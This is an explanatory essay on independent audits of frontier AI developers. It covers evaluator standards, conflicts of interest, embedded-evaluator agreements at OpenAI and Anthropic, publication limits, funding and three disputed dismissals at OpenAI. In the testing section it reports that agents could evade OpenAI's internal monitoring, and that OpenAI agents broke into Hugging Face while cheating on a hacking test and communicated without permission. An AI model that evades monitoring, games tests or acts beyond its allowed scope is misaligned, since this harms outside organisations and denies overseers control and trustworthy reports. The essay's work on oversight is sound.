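Audit firms' dependence on client fees is harder to solve. Independence rules in other industries commonly treat a client as a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15% and at least 11 to keep each below 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, or that firms could also take on other kinds of work. At AAL-3, they would not let the audited company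 pay the auditor at all, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### Standards from evaluators and insurers

Evaluators had started writing their own rules before the proposal appeared. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, produced AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025.

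AEF-1 mainly covers the terms on which evaluators work. It bars payment that depends on the findings, protects the evaluator's choice of methods, and calls for disclosure of conflicts of interest. Readers should be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication. These rules make a test easier to trust, but a weak test could meet them if the evaluator was open about its weaknesses.

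Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that even AEF-1's rules on independence have large gaps. He imagines an evaluator who left an AI company and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. The company's investor also funds the evaluator's new organisation through a charity. Halfway through an evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1's employment check would miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that its rules would let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

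The objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator may soften a report for fear that the company won't invite them back, and no disclosure form can remove that fear. A law that guaranteed access, or an overseer that assigned evaluators to companies, would reduce it.

An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced how people and charitable money move between the Forum's 12 members, AI companies and the effective altruism movement. One example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who had also been a founding adviser at Transluce. He is also one of Brundage's co-authors, listed under the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certificate. These ties show how small the field is, but not that any evaluator changed a finding. METR has published conclusions that embarrassed the companies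 it depends on for access.

The AI Underwriting Company's certificate, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that businesses use rather than whole frontier developers. It requires adversarial testing, which under the 2025 launch version outside testers had to repeat about every three months. Brundage and colleagues cite the company's standard as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

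An insurer has a better reason than most certifiers to want a hard test, because it pays when the agent fails. But it also wants to sell policies, and it may exclude the worst losses from coverage. Even according to the proposal, insurance is likely to work best for ordinary business risks and less well for the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models.

### What testing found, and whom it hurt

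From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, worked inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep many of their actions from being monitored.

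The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. An auditor with a control catalogue could have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring system and kept its logs, but would have had no reason to suspect that an agent could evade the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

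Other tests led to attacks on outside organisations. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on their hacking test. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations after attacks by its own models.

These accidents are a strong argument for safer tests. A bank undergoing a live attack test has agreed to it, unlike Hugging Face, and the testers have insurance, a supervisor and a way to shut down their tools. Human testers also usually respect the limits in their contract, while an AI agent told to win may try to get around them. The people running the test therefore need barriers that work even when the agent ignores its instructions, and someone watching who can stop it.

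The argument for fewer tests is weaker. If OpenAI had never run that evaluation, Hugging Face would have avoided that attack, but the agents would have reached customers with the same abilities and possibly the same willingness to cheat. Most customers do not ask an agent to hack anything, so ordinary use may be less dangerous than a hacking test, but a developer can only find out how much less by testing.

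A short halt to testing makes sense while engineers repair a leaking test environment. But the developer may keep training and releasing models during the halt, relying only on old results. It could avoid this by holding back any new model until outsiders can safely test it.

Safer tests would still leave much unknown. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make results informative about settings the testers didn't try. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, adds that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many agents working together. The Hugging Face attack involved agents that communicated with one another without permission, so testing one agent alone might not have predicted it.

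### From a pledge to contracts

Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and question the people building it, instead of receiving a nearly finished version shortly before release. The White House accord that month also included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

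More than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. They also wanted companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let those organisations say where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff. Under their conditions, a frontier developer could not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it.

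Anthropic's first choice of evaluator did not fit that last condition well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly.

Anthropic's agreement with METR was much closer to what the signatories had asked for. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams by 15 October. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

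OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi sets out the terms and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but argues that they get far less access than an employee would.

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Time or staff | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six employees | No veto on findings; METR can publicly question redactions |
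| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a company risk report | Early stage | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and whether models behave as intended | Early stage | More limited access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material |
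| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run at first | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Pilot | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

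OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they had not settled the scope. Transluce and OpenAI planned a further assessment in early 2027, with deeper access and lasting about eight weeks.

Zvi notes that the evaluators had no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and could talk only to certain people. He fears that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge, but acknowledges that the short pilots might lead to something fuller. Both readings fit what OpenAI had done by then, though the planned follow-up with Transluce modestly favours the second.

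In July METR had one researcher inside OpenAI for three weeks, and by October it had six people inside Anthropic. A month later it agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. One organisation can learn a lot from working inside two rival companies, but developers and the public would then rely heavily on its methods and judgement.

### What evaluators may publish

After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers therefore could not tell whether a detail was missing because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing.

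Anthropic later agreed to more openness with METR. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted text. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish anything. Reuters had earlier reported that both companies wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. These fears are reasonable because an evaluator may need to see the training methods that a competitor would most like to copy.

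Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep an engineer's true account from being published when no document backs it up.

Technology might eventually ease the conflict over secrets. In one experiment, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware that let an evaluator test a model without seeing its secrets and kept the tests hidden from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that this has worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

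### Who pays the evaluators

Most of these evaluators are non-profits, and philanthropists have paid for much of their work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying "the problem, as always, is money". Anthropic was discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds. This keeps evaluators from being paid by the companies they evaluate, but it limits the number of evaluations. Bak-Coleman also complains that some of the donors have stakes in AI companies.

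Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, would convene its founding members and provide the initial money. No assessor would then depend on direct payment from the company it assesses.

A central pool might achieve little without the random assignment and re-checks used in Gujarat, because developers could still choose lenient evaluators. Developers would also have some influence over a fund that their own association set up, so it would need independent managers.

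### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal records for that investigation, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR.

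Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said the message to her former colleagues was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

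OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, agreed with the researchers about the need to monitor models, and was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

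Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three dispute its explanation. The contracts OpenAI signed in November show that it did not abandon outside evaluators, as Korbak and Balesni had feared it might, but they do not show why it dismissed the three. The three regard the contracts' terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

The two accounts may also overlap. An employee who helps an evaluator has to decide many times a day what he may reveal, and he and his employer could honestly disagree about the limit. Clear written rules for these conversations would protect both. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These interviews matter more after the dismissals, because an employee who fears for his job will say little with a manager in the room.

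### Records of decisions and tests of behaviour

Employees and internal documents matter to an audit because some failures leave no trace in a model. Suppose the chatbot company's rules require a safety committee to approve every release, but a manager releases the new version before the committee meets. Testers could attack that version for months, find it safe, and never learn that the company had broken its own rule. The next model it rushed out might be dangerous. An auditor could discover the violation in an afternoon by comparing the release date with the committee's minutes.

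This is the best argument for company-wide audits, and it means auditors need records. They also need records to find undisclosed models, since nobody can attack a model without knowing it exists. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments up to December 2025 had focused on models and paid comparatively little attention to how companies managed risk.

Even if the committee did meet, read a long report and approved the release in careful minutes, the company's testers could have missed a jailbreak. Every record would be in order, but the chatbot would still write phishing emails for anyone who knew the jailbreak. Someone would have to attack the chatbot to find the flaw, because a more thorough review of the minutes would not reveal it.

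Logs of what a model has done are a partial exception because, unlike a policy or a signature, they are evidence of behaviour. METR and Redwood learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack from internal records, and METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts of the agents' work. But logs cover only situations that have already arisen, and only if the logging worked. The summer pilot revealed a way for agents to avoid monitoring, so an auditor at OpenAI who relied on the logs alone could have missed the most important actions.

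An auditor with both kinds of access can use a list of training runs to choose which models to attack, and can use a successful attack to decide which approvals to question. A combined audit takes much longer and reveals more secrets, so developers have so far mostly agreed to only parts of it. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four November assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Illinois auditors will check this, but they don't have to test a model.

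METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to a combined audit, because METR can report on the company's practices as well as its models. It would still fall short of the full access that AAL-3 requires, because the architecture is off limits. It is also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it if the findings became too uncomfortable.
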